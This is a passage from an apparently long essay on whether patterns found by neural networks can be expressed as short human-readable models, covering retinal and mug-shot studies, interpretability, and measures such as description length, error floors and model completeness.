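Researchers trained a network to classify retinal photographs as male or female, using 3,306 images. Heat maps of the areas that most influenced its classifications highlighted mainly the blood vessels and the optic disc. The researchers then used a computer to alter photographs so that the network would classify them as more male or more female. The "male" versions gained thick tubes resembling blood vessels and a sharper optic disc. The researchers used these observations to write 14 hypotheses about how male and female retinas differ. Nine held in 100 new photographs, and five of the nine held again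 in another 400.

The five surviving hypotheses are that men's retinal blood vessels are longer in total, have more junctions, have more branches, and cover more of the upper outer part of the retina, and that the area around the optic disc is darker in men. The differences are small. Men averaged 349 vessel junctions and women 333, with a standard deviation of more than 50 within each sex.

The team then taught these features to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no medical experience of retinas. The lesson, about 15 minutes long, was a short presentation followed by 50 practice pairs with feedback. In tests before and after the lesson, participants saw 100 pairs of photographs and picked the man's eye in each. The ophthalmologists improved from 51.6% correct to 65.9%, and the others from 52.0% to 66.2%.

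Years of looking at retinas gave the doctors no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this result with a study of people who sort day-old chicks by sex, a job that supposedly takes long experience. Beginners did about as well as the professionals once researchers had explained a simple distinguishing feature to them. In both cases, finding the feature seems to have been much harder than learning it.

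But people may have learned more than the five features. If the features were unrelated to one another and followed bell curves, someone who measured all five perfectly would pick the man's eye in about 65% of pairs. Several are closely related, so the true figure is probably lower, yet people who only looked at the photographs reached 66%. They may have picked up something unnamed from the practice pairs, or the test pairs may have been easier than average. A group that practised without hearing about the features would have helped separate these explanations.

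An AUC measures how well someone or something chooses between two photographs, so people and networks can be compared directly. People scored 0.66, not far below the 0.73 that the researchers' own network scored on photographs from the Vancouver hospital that also supplied the images for testing the hypotheses. But the best earlier network, trained on about 1.8 million images, had reached 0.97, so people were not taught most of the signal that networks can detect.

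### Naming what judges see in a face

People sometimes use a pattern that nobody has noticed. Judges in the United States decide whether defendants wait for trial in jail or at home, and by law they are supposed to base this on the risk each defendant poses. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, trained a network to predict these decisions from mug shots alone. The network accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the variation in the decisions that any of their models could predict. It was predicting what the judge would do, not whether the defendant would commit a crime.

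Age, sex, race, skin colour and the facial traits that psychologists had already studied, such as apparent trustworthiness, explained 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions. To find out what else the network used, the researchers had a computer alter faces to raise or lower the predicted chance of detention while changing the rest of the face as little as possible. They then paid members of the public to guess which face in each pair the network rated as more likely to be jailed, because if they had interpreted the faces themselves, they might have seen whatever they expected.

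A summary from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes one such trial. Each of 54 participants looked at 50 pairs and learned after each guess whether it was right. With practice they were correct about two-thirds of the time. Nearly 40% of them said the difference was how well groomed the person looked. The researchers then produced new pairs that did not differ in grooming, and participants named a second feature, "heavy-faced", meaning a wider or puffier face.

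Other people rated real mug shots for these features, and the ratings predicted judges' decisions. The detention rate was 5.5 percentage points lower for the best-groomed quarter of defendants than for the worst-groomed, and 7 points lower for those with the heaviest faces than for those with the least heavy. For comparison, the rates for defendants arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes differed by only 4.8 points. Staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known about either feature.

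The two names capture only part of what the network found. Between the defendants with the highest and lowest predicted chances of detention, again comparing quarters, the gap was 20.4 points. If grooming and heaviness are unrelated and their effects add up, their share of the variation behind that gap is roughly

(5.5² + 7²) / 20.4² ≈ 0.19

or about a fifth. This calculation is rough. Human ratings are imprecise, which lowers the estimate, and any overlap between the two features would mean that it is too high. Ludwig and Mullainathan themselves write that the two features explain far more of the network's predictions than any previously known factor except sex.

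Grooming and heaviness may also just be correlated with something else that judges respond to. To test this, the researchers asked people to act as judges and showed them criminal records beside faces that a computer had randomly altered. Participants were more likely to jail people whose faces looked less groomed or less heavy. This supports a causal effect, at least on people acting as judges in an experiment.

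The procedure could go on to a third feature and a fourth. If each new feature explained less of the signal than the one before, the list might become too long to remember while part of the useful signal was still unnamed. People would then understand each feature but be unable to use them all together.

### Formulas from networks

In physics, researchers can try to replace a network with an equation. This is a form of distillation, which means replacing a large trained model with a smaller or more readable one that predicts nearly as well. The usual tool is symbolic regression, in which a computer builds formulas out of variables, constants and operations such as multiplication, keeps the best ones, and varies them. It looks for a formula f with a low value of

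error(f) + λ · length(f)

where λ sets how much accuracy a formula must gain to justify each additional symbol.

The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length, so the search works best on small problems. In 2020 Miles Cranmer and colleagues used a network to divide a large problem into small ones. Their network simulated moving particles by passing a message between each pair and adding up the messages each particle received. The researchers forced the messages to be as short as possible. After training, the messages were rescaled versions of the forces between the particles, and symbolic regression could recover the force law from them. Alen Shapiro had made a chess ending readable similarly, by breaking it into questions that players could name.

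The same team trained a network to estimate how densely dark matter is concentrated at points in a simulated universe, using the masses and positions of nearby structures. They then used symbolic regression to produce a new formula. On the kind of data used for training, the network's average error was 0.063 and the formula's was 0.081. The network's advantage did not extend to the densest regions, which the researchers had held back from training. There its error rose to 0.142, while the formula's rose only to 0.089.

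In 2022 Pablo Lemos and colleagues applied the method to 30 years of real data on the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. They extracted Newton's law of gravity, and their network also estimated the bodies' masses. They had built in a good deal of physics, including Newton's second and third laws of motion and the assumption that all directions in space are equivalent.

Recent scientific networks rarely come with such formulas. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, observe that AI has moved through the history of physics in reverse. Early programs searched for explicit equations, as Kepler did, while GraphCast and AlphaFold predict without equations, more like ancient astronomers who forecast eclipses from cycles. They attribute the change to incentives, since developers now mostly build systems for predictive power. Few people have been looking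 for formulas, so the shortage is a poor guide to how many exist.

### Good orbits from a bad theory

A network can predict well without having anything like the right law inside it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa, Mullainathan and two colleagues trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further on examples of the force acting on each planet. If the network had organised its knowledge around Newton's law, it should have learned the forces easily and correctly, including for new systems.

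The researchers fitted formulas to the network's force predictions and got strange expressions that had little to do with masses and distances and that differed for each sample of solar systems. They concluded that the network had learned methods that worked for predicting orbits but did not transfer to a closely related task.

Someone who studied only this network's internal workings might conclude that planetary motion is hopelessly complicated. But accurate predicted positions contain the force law even if the network never represents it. From three successive positions x of a planet, at intervals of Δt, anyone can estimate its acceleration:

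a(t) ≈ [x(t + Δt) − 2x(t) + x(t − Δt)] / Δt²

If the predictions are precise enough, fitting a formula to these accelerations would give Newton's law. A network can therefore use a strange method to make predictions that a short law describes.

A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu and colleagues, 2026), found that the result depends on how researchers set up the training, even when the simulated world stays the same. When they had the network predict positions as continuous numbers and added noise to the earlier positions it received, it learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit a whole orbit and instead formed internal quantities that corresponded to forces. So even in a world with a simple law, a machine may use different concepts depending on how it is trained.

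### Reading a network's parts

Other researchers try to understand a network piece by piece. Its basic units are neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on a number. Researchers have often found neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated things. The standard explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have shown this to be possible in small artificial networks. Many researchers therefore train additional networks, called sparse autoencoders, to rewrite a large model's activity in terms of features that are easier to name.

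Superposition can make a network look harder to understand than it is, because a neuron that mixes several features is hard to interpret even if each feature is simple. Failing to understand a network is therefore weak evidence that the world contains regularities too complex for humans to grasp. But a short name for a feature may leave out much of what it does, and understanding each part is not enough to understand the whole, as in the example of the million pushes, where every entry on the list was clear. If a model had a million features and each needed a ten-word description, the full list would run to ten million words, about the length of a hundred novels, and would still leave out how the features work together.

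### Shared concepts or alien ones

These trials would be easier to interpret if we knew whether capable learners tend to form the same concepts. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth thinks they do, and calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. He argues that most details of a thing have no influence on anything far away from it. Somebody across the room from a container of gas can be affected by its temperature but not by the path of any one molecule. Any learner that predicts distant things will therefore find the same few summaries useful. Machta and colleagues similarly found that only a few combinations of parameters still matter after many steps. If Wentworth is right, most of a machine's useful concepts should have human equivalents or at least be learnable by people.

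Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed this work in 2023 and found a large gap between the hypothesis and the theorems meant to support it. The theorems describe which information survives over long distances under idealised conditions, but they do not prove that real learners, with limited data and computing power, will settle on the same summaries. The reviewers also thought the hypothesis needed much more experimental testing.

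Minyoung Huh and colleagues provided some evidence that different models' representations converge in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). For each picture in a collection, they listed the other pictures that a model represented most similarly, and measured how much the lists from different models overlapped. The overlap was greater among more capable vision models. Lists from better language models, which had only the pictures' captions, also overlapped more with those from vision models. Huh and colleagues proposed that all such models are approaching a shared statistical representation of reality.

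Language and vision models agreed little in absolute terms, scoring about 0.16 where 1 would mean identical lists. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference that needed explaining. Gröger, Wen and Brbić later argued that large models can appear similar partly because of their size. According to Pierucci and colleagues, correcting for this substantially weakened the evidence for overall convergence, but models still agreed about which items are close neighbours. Today's models also learn from pictures and text that people chose to produce, so they might resemble one another, and us, for that reason alone.

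In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that a language model may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call these xeno-representations. Researchers might locate such a representation, measure when it is active and show that changing it changes the model's behaviour, without being able to say what it means. Convergence between models would not rule this out, because they could converge on the same alien distinction.

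They support the idea with a mathematical argument. In an idealised network whose activations can take any value, the possible properties of its internal states outnumber all the descriptions people could ever write. This is correct but proves little about real networks. A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each can be described completely in 16 billion bits, and describing any distinction it makes need not take many more. This leaves Smith's original question about length, unless people lack certain concepts for some other reason, as McGinn believes they do for consciousness. Pierucci and colleagues agree that experiments are needed to determine whether trained models contain such distinctions.

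The best-known candidates for regularities too complex for humans to grasp come from chess. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a 270-million-parameter network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, in its early layers with up to 85% accuracy. Accuracy dropped to 50–65% in the deeper layers, which are closer to the choice of a move. They describe this as a drift towards alien representations.

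A simpler explanation may be that the deep layers have to produce a move, and a network that has already used the idea of centre control to choose one doesn't need to keep that idea in a readable form. To show that the deep layers contain concepts humans can't grasp, researchers would have to find something in them that improves play, then fail to teach it to people despite serious attempts. Schut and colleagues did find unfamiliar concepts in AlphaZero's late layers, but grandmasters seem to have learned several of them.

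### Measuring what remains untranslated

A successful lesson shows that people can grasp at least the part of a pattern they learned, but a failed one is much harder to interpret. The pupils may have had too little time, the researchers may have looked at the wrong part of the network, or the network may have used a clumsy method for a simple problem, as with the orbits. Counting successes and failures is also misleading, because researchers choose which concepts to teach, and people can learn one feature of a pattern while missing most of it.

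It is more informative to measure how much of the machine's advantage remains after the best available translation. Usable information, which Xu and colleagues defined relative to a set of permitted predictors, provides a suitable unit:

R = I_machine(X→Y) − I_people(X→Y)

The first term is the usable information for the machine, and the second is the usable information for people who have had the lesson. R is the untranslated remainder, in bits.

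The figures are most complete for the retina. When men and women are equally common, knowing someone's sex provides 1 bit of information. The table converts each AUC into bits, assuming that scores for the two sexes follow bell curves of equal width.

| Predictor | AUC | Usable information |
|---|---|---|
| People after a 15-minute lesson | 0.66 | 0.06 bits |
| Delavari's network | 0.73 | 0.12 bits |
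| Regression on named retinal measurements | 0.78 | 0.19 bits |
| Best network | 0.97 | 0.68 bits |

*Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* describes the earlier work that the regression comes from. The regression used measurements that doctors already knew how to make, such as the angles of blood vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour around it, in photographs of young adults. The lesson conveyed about half of what Delavari's network could do, but less than a tenth of what the best network could do. Named measurements captured a little over a quarter of the best network's information, leaving about half a bit uncaptured.

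That remainder is only approximate, because the four figures come from different photographs of different people. Part of it may also be specific to the images used to test the best network. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a network that was right 86.5% of the time on photographs from its own source and 78.6% on photographs from another hospital. A fair comparison would test the network, the measurements and trained people on the same new photographs. A remainder found on familiar data can disappear on new data. The dark-matter formula was less accurate than the network on familiar data but more accurate in the densest regions, where the network therefore had no advantage left to translate.

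R is an upper limit on how much of the machine's advantage is beyond human understanding, and each better explanation can lower it. In 2018 none of the retinal signal had been translated. Half a bit may still be untranslated today because it consists of thousands of faint differences, or because nobody has yet thought of the right five things to measure. If several teams worked on the same network for years with steadily better tools, and R levelled off well above zero, it would become much more likely that the untranslated part consists of thousands of faint differences.

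Researchers have started to automate the translation. *Xeno-Interpretability* describes a method called natural language autoencoders, in which one network describes a model's activations in words and another reconstructs the activations from the description. The accuracy of the reconstruction measures how much information the words preserve. This is far cheaper than recruiting grandmasters, but the two networks could come to pass information through odd word choices that mean nothing to a human reader. To find out how much people have learned, researchers would still have to test how much the descriptions improve people's predictions.

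## How to test the claim without asking whether people understand

Whether people understand a pattern depends on who they are, what tools they have and how hard they have tried. Eye doctors could only guess whether a retina belonged to a man or a woman, but after a 15-minute lesson they were right two-thirds of the time. People failed for 27 years to find the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but once it was found, several of them simplified it within days. Failure shows only that certain people have not understood a pattern by a certain date, so researchers who tested Smith's claim by waiting for everyone to give up would never know when to stop.

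Researchers can replace human comprehension with two limits, one on the length of a model and one on the computing it needs. They have to set both limits before anyone sees the results.

### Setting the limits

At eight bits a character, 1,000 bits is about two lines of print, 25,000 bits is a page, and 5 million bits is a book of 200 pages. Any single limit on what counts as a short model is arbitrary, so it is better to use several and report the best prediction at each. A reader who thinks a page is too generous can then look up the result for two lines.

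The computing limit might be one second per prediction on a named computer, and the large network has to meet it too. Without the limit, the laws of quantum mechanics would count as a short model of nearly everything in chemistry, although nobody could use them to compute the behavior of a large protein.

Length also depends on the language the model is written in. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) argues that "prefer the simpler model" has no definite meaning until one chooses an encoding. A researcher could invent a language in which a single symbol stands for an entire trained network, making the network one symbol long. Choosing an ordinary programming language and its standard library in advance prevents this trick.

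### The steps in order

1. Fix the outcome to predict, the inputs and the measure of error. Give a sealed test set to somebody who builds none of the models.
2. Look for leaks and shortcuts by scrambling the labels and by testing on new sites and later dates.
3. Estimate the irreducible error.
4. Search for the best short model at each length limit.
5. Train large models on the same data.
6. Plot each model's held-out loss against its description length.
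7. Repeat the comparison under distribution shift.
8. Where possible, change the inputs by experiment and see whether the outcomes change as the models predict.

The fourth step deserves as much effort as the fifth. The aftershock network, for example, looked impressive until somebody tried a good two-parameter model.

### Leaks and shortcuts

To scramble the labels, researchers randomly reassign the outcomes among the cases and rerun the whole analysis, including the choice of inputs. No model should then beat the baseline on held-out cases by more than small chance variation. If one does, information about the test outcomes has leaked into the analysis. This happens, for example, when an analyst uses all the cases to pick the 20 most promising of 10,000 measurements and only then sets some cases aside for testing.

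A high score on the training cases doesn't show that a network has found a regularity, because image networks can fit scrambled labels perfectly. In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) measured how much a network could compress the labels of handwritten digits, counting the information needed to specify the network. It compressed the true labels well but did not compress the scrambled ones at all.

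Scrambling cannot expose a shortcut, because it destroys the shortcut too. To test for a suspected shortcut, researchers can give a model only the part of the input that would contain it. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) did this in *Data Checklist* with a collection of sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The full pairs provided 0.969 bits of usable information. The words that the two sentences had in common provided 0.289 bits on their own, although the answer should depend on the words that differ. In a collection of tweets labelled for hate speech, a list of offensive words provided 0.563 of the 0.649 available bits. A large model could therefore get most of the usable information in those tweets from the offensive words alone, without learning any long pattern.

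Testing a model on data from new sites and later dates can reveal shortcuts that nobody suspected. These tests are harder to arrange, which may be why so many studies test only on a random split.

### Patterns that size alone guarantees

Large datasets also contain patterns that mean nothing. In *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, Calude and Longo (2016) argued against Anderson's view that correlation is enough, using Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when order becomes unavoidable. Their simplest example is a string of 0s and 1s. In 01100110, neither symbol appears at three evenly spaced positions, but adding a ninth symbol of either kind creates such a trio. All 512 strings of nine symbols contain one, and long enough strings must contain longer evenly spaced series. A similar theorem covers relations among the items in any large enough database. These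 theorems apply to random data, such as coin tosses, as well as to real records.

Calude and Longo call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database. They conclude that most correlations are spurious, because most long strings are incompressible. Their argument is a good answer to Anderson but a weaker one to Smith. It gives every possible string equal weight, and we have no reason to think that records of weather or proteins are drawn at random from all possible strings.

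The guaranteed patterns also fail to predict new data. Someone who finds three evenly spaced heads in nine tosses has an even chance of being wrong about the tenth. Testing patterns on held-out data therefore eliminates most of them, but if researchers try enough, some will pass by luck. If each worthless pattern has a 1% chance of passing, about ten out of a thousand will.

Without held-out data, researchers can still subtract the amount of pattern that any dataset of the same size must contain. Pawliuk and Waddell (2017), in *Using Ramsey theory to measure unavoidable spurious correlations in Big Data*, studied patterns among trios. If every two members of a large group are either similar or dissimilar, at least about a quarter of all trios must be uniform, meaning that their three pairs are all similar or all dissimilar. They examined 16 votes by 435 members of the US Congress in 1984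 and found that 59% of trios were uniform when two members counted as similar if their records differed on at most five votes. Only the excess over a quarter can be meaningful, and some of that excess is expected from the share of similar pairs alone. If a share p of the pairs are similar, and chance alone decides which ones, the expected share of uniform trios is p³ + (1 − p)³, which is 25% when p is 0.5 but 52% when p is 0.8.

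Calude and Longo's second argument is that nobody can reliably predict by analogy with the past, because complicated systems take too long to repeat themselves. In one example, 100 numbered balls start in one urn, and a second urn is empty. Every second, somebody draws a number at random and moves that ball to the other urn. On average, it takes 2¹⁰⁰ seconds for all the balls to be back in the first urn, about three trillion times the age of the universe. The arithmetic is right, but the learned weather models show that prediction doesn't require a complete repeat.

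### Estimating the floor

*Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) shows that accuracy means little without an estimate of the best accuracy that the inputs allow. In its example, 55% accuracy is a striking success when predicting whether a stock will rise but a failure when predicting which way a planet will move. The floor is the lowest error possible with the inputs available.

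The most direct method is to observe the same inputs many times. Fudenberg and colleagues build a lookup table that predicts, for each distinct set of inputs, the average outcome of the training cases with those inputs. With enough repeats, no other rule based on the same inputs can do noticeably better. The method doesn't work when inputs rarely recur, as with photographs. In that case, the loss a trained model has already reached gives an upper limit on the lowest achievable loss.

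For yes-or-no questions, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, proposed a method that needs neither a model nor the inputs. They ask many people to label each item. If a fraction cᵢ of them say yes to item i, the best possible guess about that item is wrong a fraction min(cᵢ, 1 − cᵢ) of the time, so

floor ≈ (1/n) Σ min(cᵢ, 1 − cᵢ)

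A picture that 40 out of 50 people call an animal adds 0.2 to the sum. If a model's error falls below the floor, its developers may have overfitted it to the test set.

*Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that the estimate can be wrong in either direction. Too few labels make it too low. With one label per picture, every cᵢ is 0 or 1 and the floor appears to be zero. For a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with about 50 labels per picture, the paper proves that this underestimate is no more than 0.28 percentage points. Yet on the same pictures the estimated floor was above the error of an actual network, which was wrong only 0.05% of the time. The labellers had seen the pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, whereas the official labels in effect came from the full-size versions, so the estimate included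 the labellers' trouble with tiny pictures.

This is a serious problem for a test of Smith's claim, because it makes the test depend on human comprehension again. If 50 eye doctors untrained in the task each judged whether a retina was a man's, they would split roughly evenly, and the estimated error floor would be close to 50%, though networks are wrong far less often. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) cites simulations by Richie and colleagues showing that agreement between labellers is not an upper limit on a model's performance. To test for a pattern that people may be unable to see, researchers need repeated outcomes, such as several metal samples made to the same recipe, rather than repeated opinions.

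A network's own confidence can't be used instead, even if it is well calibrated. Forecasts are well calibrated if events rated at 70% happen 70% of the time. If half of all samples crack, someone who always answers "50%" is perfectly calibrated, but Ishida's formula would turn those answers into an error floor of 50%, however predictable the cracks are.

Neuroscientists have a similar difficulty when they test how well a model predicts brain activity. They show people the same picture or film n times and estimate the highest correlation that any model could achieve with the average response:

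ceiling = √( σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_n²/n) )

Here σ_s² is the variance of the repeatable signal and σ_n² is the variance of the noise in one showing. If the noise has four times the variance of the signal, four showings give a ceiling of 0.71. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, found that the usual methods underestimate this ceiling in various settings. One reason is that brains may differ consistently in how they respond, and some methods count these differences as noise. These underestimates make short models look closer to perfect than they are.

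### Completeness

With an estimate of the floor, researchers can calculate what Fudenberg and colleagues call a model's *completeness*:

completeness = (naive loss − model's loss) / (naive loss − floor)

A naive rule scores 0%, and a model that predicts as well as the inputs allow scores 100%.

They tried this on 8,906 answers from 179 students, who stated the smallest certain payment they would accept in place of each of 50 gambles. The naive rule, which predicts the gamble's average payoff, had a squared error of 103.81. Prospect theory's error was 67.38, only slightly above the lookup table's 65.58, so prospect theory was 95% complete. Expected utility theory, with an error of 99.67, was 11% complete.

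Such figures apply only to the chosen inputs and dataset. Each of the 50 gambles had only two possible payoffs, and a network clearly beat prospect theory on the thousands of more varied gambles that Peterson and colleagues collected. A model of how people play an unfamiliar game was 68% complete on one set of games and 97% complete on another.

A theory can have low completeness even when the pattern it misses is short. Fudenberg and colleagues also asked people to make up strings of eight coin tosses, and tried to predict the eighth toss from the first seven. This is somewhat possible because people are bad at imitating chance, but the best theory the researchers tested was only 24% complete. The lookup table that defined 100% had 128 rows, one for each possible string of seven tosses. At eight bits a row, the whole table fits in about two lines of print.

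High completeness can mislead as well, because a flexible enough theory will fit almost anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with a measure of how much conceivable behaviour a theory rules out. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, drew each theory's parameters from values that earlier studies had made plausible, instead of fitting them. Expected utility theory kept 85% of its fitted completeness and prospect theory kept 66%. Disappointment aversion kept 3%, so nearly all of its success had come from fitting. Fitted values are part of the model, so a test of Smith's claim has to count them towards the model's length.

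### How long a network is

Counting parameters is a bad way to measure length. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* gives the example of the curves sin(αx), which have a single parameter. With the right α, the curve can match any pattern of positive and negative signs at any number of suitably placed points. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (2019) describes a way to fit any dataset with one parameter. The parameter encodes the dataset in its digits, which may number in the tens of thousands, and 10,000 digits hold about 33,000 bits.

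Two theories with the same number of parameters can also differ greatly in how many patterns they could fit. In *Theory as data compression* (2026), two popular criteria that penalise only the number of parameters failed to recover expected utility theory when it was compared with a rival that had just as many. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains a better measure, which depends on how many distinguishable sets of predictions a model contains.

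Figures that Blier and Ollivier collected show how far a parameter count can overstate the length of a neural network. They cover networks that recognise handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs:

| How to store the network | Digits: bits | Digits: correct | Photographs: bits | Photographs: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every parameter in full | 8.6 million | 98.4% | 428 million | 92.9% |
| Compressed after training | 400,000 | 98.4% | 14 million | 93.3% |
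| Trained along a few random directions | 9,280 | 90% | 92,800 | 70% |

Compression shortened the networks' descriptions more than twentyfold without reducing accuracy. In the last row, training could change the digit network only along 290 random directions. Anyone can regenerate those directions from a short random seed, so the description needs only 290 numbers of 32 bits each.

The table is a rough version of the plot in step 6. A program less than half a page long can read 90% of the digits, but these methods needed several hundred thousand more bits to remove most of the remaining errors. All the lengths are upper limits, because somebody may find a shorter program that does as well.

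Blier and Ollivier got their best compression by sending the labels without sending the network itself. In their method, a sender and a receiver both have the 60,000 training images and the same training program, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the first few labels uncompressed. Both then train a network on them, and its predictions let the sender encode the next labels in fewer bits. They retrain and continue. The complete set of labels takes 4,100 bits this way, compared with 199,000 bits without a model, and both end up with a network that is right 99.5% of the time.

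Subtracting the labels' code length under the finished network gives essentially the same quantity as the training-curve estimate described earlier. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* that, for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, this quantity is on average an upper limit on the description length of the trained parameters, given the images and the training procedure. In experiments on photographs, it also had correlations above 0.9 with how much worse the networks did on new pictures than on the training pictures.

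4,100 bits are not enough to read handwriting, because the receiver also needs the 60,000 images, which take up far more space than the network. The figure measures what the labels added to the images. A fair comparison with a formula on a page would use the length of a model that works without its training data.

### A worked example

Suppose a laboratory has records of a great many alloy samples, half of which cracked under load. The inputs are each sample's recipe and heat treatment. These losses, all invented, are in bits per sample on the sealed test set:

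- Answering "50%" every time: 1.00
- The best model that fits on a page: 0.80
- A large network: 0.60
- The estimated floor, from repeated samples of the same recipes: 0.55

The network has demonstrated a gain of 0.40 bits over the baseline, and the short model captures half of it:

(1.00 − 0.80) / (1.00 − 0.60) = 50%

Its completeness, or share of the possible gain, is a little lower:

(1.00 − 0.80) / (1.00 − 0.55) ≈ 44%

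The 50% depends only on measured losses, while the 44% also depends on the estimated floor. If the true floor were 0.30, the short model's completeness would be 29%. If the estimate were 0.65, above the network's loss, either the estimate would be wrong or the network would have been fitted partly to the test set.

On these figures, half of the demonstrated pattern doesn't fit on a page, as far as anyone knows. Later findings could change that a great deal:

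| Later finding | Short model's loss | Network's loss | Short model's share of the demonstrated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.80 | 0.60 | 50% |
| Somebody finds a better one-page formula | 0.62 | 0.60 | 95% |
| The network had relied on furnace numbers, now removed | 0.80 | 0.75 | 80% |
| Both models do worse at another laboratory | 0.90 | 0.85 | 67% |
| Mainly the short model does worse there | 0.95 | 0.62 | 13% |
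| Somebody trains a better network | 0.80 | 0.56 | 45% |

The result in the fifth row would support Smith's claim most strongly, because a long pattern would have survived a change of conditions that a short one did not. The result in the second row would do the most damage to the claim.

Raising the length limit would help to show how long a description the pattern needs. If a 200-page model reached 0.61, the pattern would be too long for a page but not for a book. Holding out entire families of alloys would then help to show whether the model contains one intricate rule or thousands of separate facts, because a fact about one recipe is of little use for an unfamiliar family.

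The number of samples matters too, because a small dataset can't support a long pattern. The outcomes of 10,000 samples contain at most 10,000 bits of information, which is less than half a page of text.

The last step is to make new samples. Suppose the network predicts fewer cracks after slow cooling. The technicians may have cooled slowly only the recipes they already trusted, in which case slow cooling would predict success without causing it. Choosing at random which samples to cool slowly would show whether it prevents cracks. If it made no difference, the 50% would still hold for predicting cracks but not for preventing them.

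### Betting against the short model

Researchers can also test directly whether the error that a short model leaves behind is noise. The short model sets the odds, and another model bets against it. The bettor starts with one pound and, before each case, divides all its money among the possible outcomes. Each case then multiplies the money by

q(y) / p(y)

where y is the actual outcome, p(y) the probability that the short model gave it, and q(y) the share that the bettor put on it. If the short model's probabilities are correct, the chance that the bettor ever has c pounds or more is at most 1/c. The mathematician Jean Ville proved this in 1939.

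In the alloy example, the network's advantage is 0.20 bits per sample. After 100 samples, its pound would typically have grown by a factor of 2²⁰, to about a million pounds, and luck would be a very poor explanation. The bettor has to place every bet before seeing the outcome, but researchers may stop whenever they like. To try 1,000 strategies, they can split the pound equally among them, which divides the winning strategy's final sum by 1,000, a loss of about 10 bits.

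Compression is the same test in another form, because the bits saved equal the logarithm of the winnings. Calude and Longo calculate that the probability of shrinking 2,048 random bits by 13.6% is less than one in 10⁸². The test can also detect very faint patterns. A rule that predicts random-looking bits correctly 51% of the time saves only about 0.0003 bits on each. Over 100,000 bits, the total saving is 29 bits, which corresponds to odds of roughly 500 million to one against chance.

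A win is evidence of a regularity even if nobody understands how the bettor did it. A loss is weaker evidence that there is no regularity, because the output of a good pseudorandom generator follows a rule, yet no efficient bettor could win against it without the key.

### What nobody can prove

Finding a short model that predicts new cases as well as the large network would refute Smith's claim for that dataset. Nobody can establish the claim as firmly, because that would require showing that no short program predicts as well, and Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data, cannot be computed.

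Limiting computing time makes an exhaustive search possible in theory but not in practice. If every model must fit on one page and answer within a second, a search of all of them would eventually finish, but there are more than 10⁷⁵⁰⁰ such programs. Even for programs of 40 bits, or five characters, a million computers would need nearly two weeks to run them all on a single case. Practical searches therefore have to skip almost all programs and may miss the right formula.

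Failing to find a one-page rule is evidence that none exists, and a better search makes that evidence stronger. Researchers could measure the quality of a search by planting rules. They would take the real inputs, generate artificial outcomes from a one-page rule with realistic noise, and see whether a team that doesn't know the rule can find it. Suppose the initial probability that a one-page rule exists for the real outcomes is 50%. If the team finds nine out of ten planted rules but nothing in the real data, that probability falls to about 9%. If it finds only one planted rule in ten, the probability falls only to about 47%. This assumes that a real rule would be as easy to find as a planted one. It might well be harder, since people would write the planted rules and would tend to write the kinds they already know how to look for.
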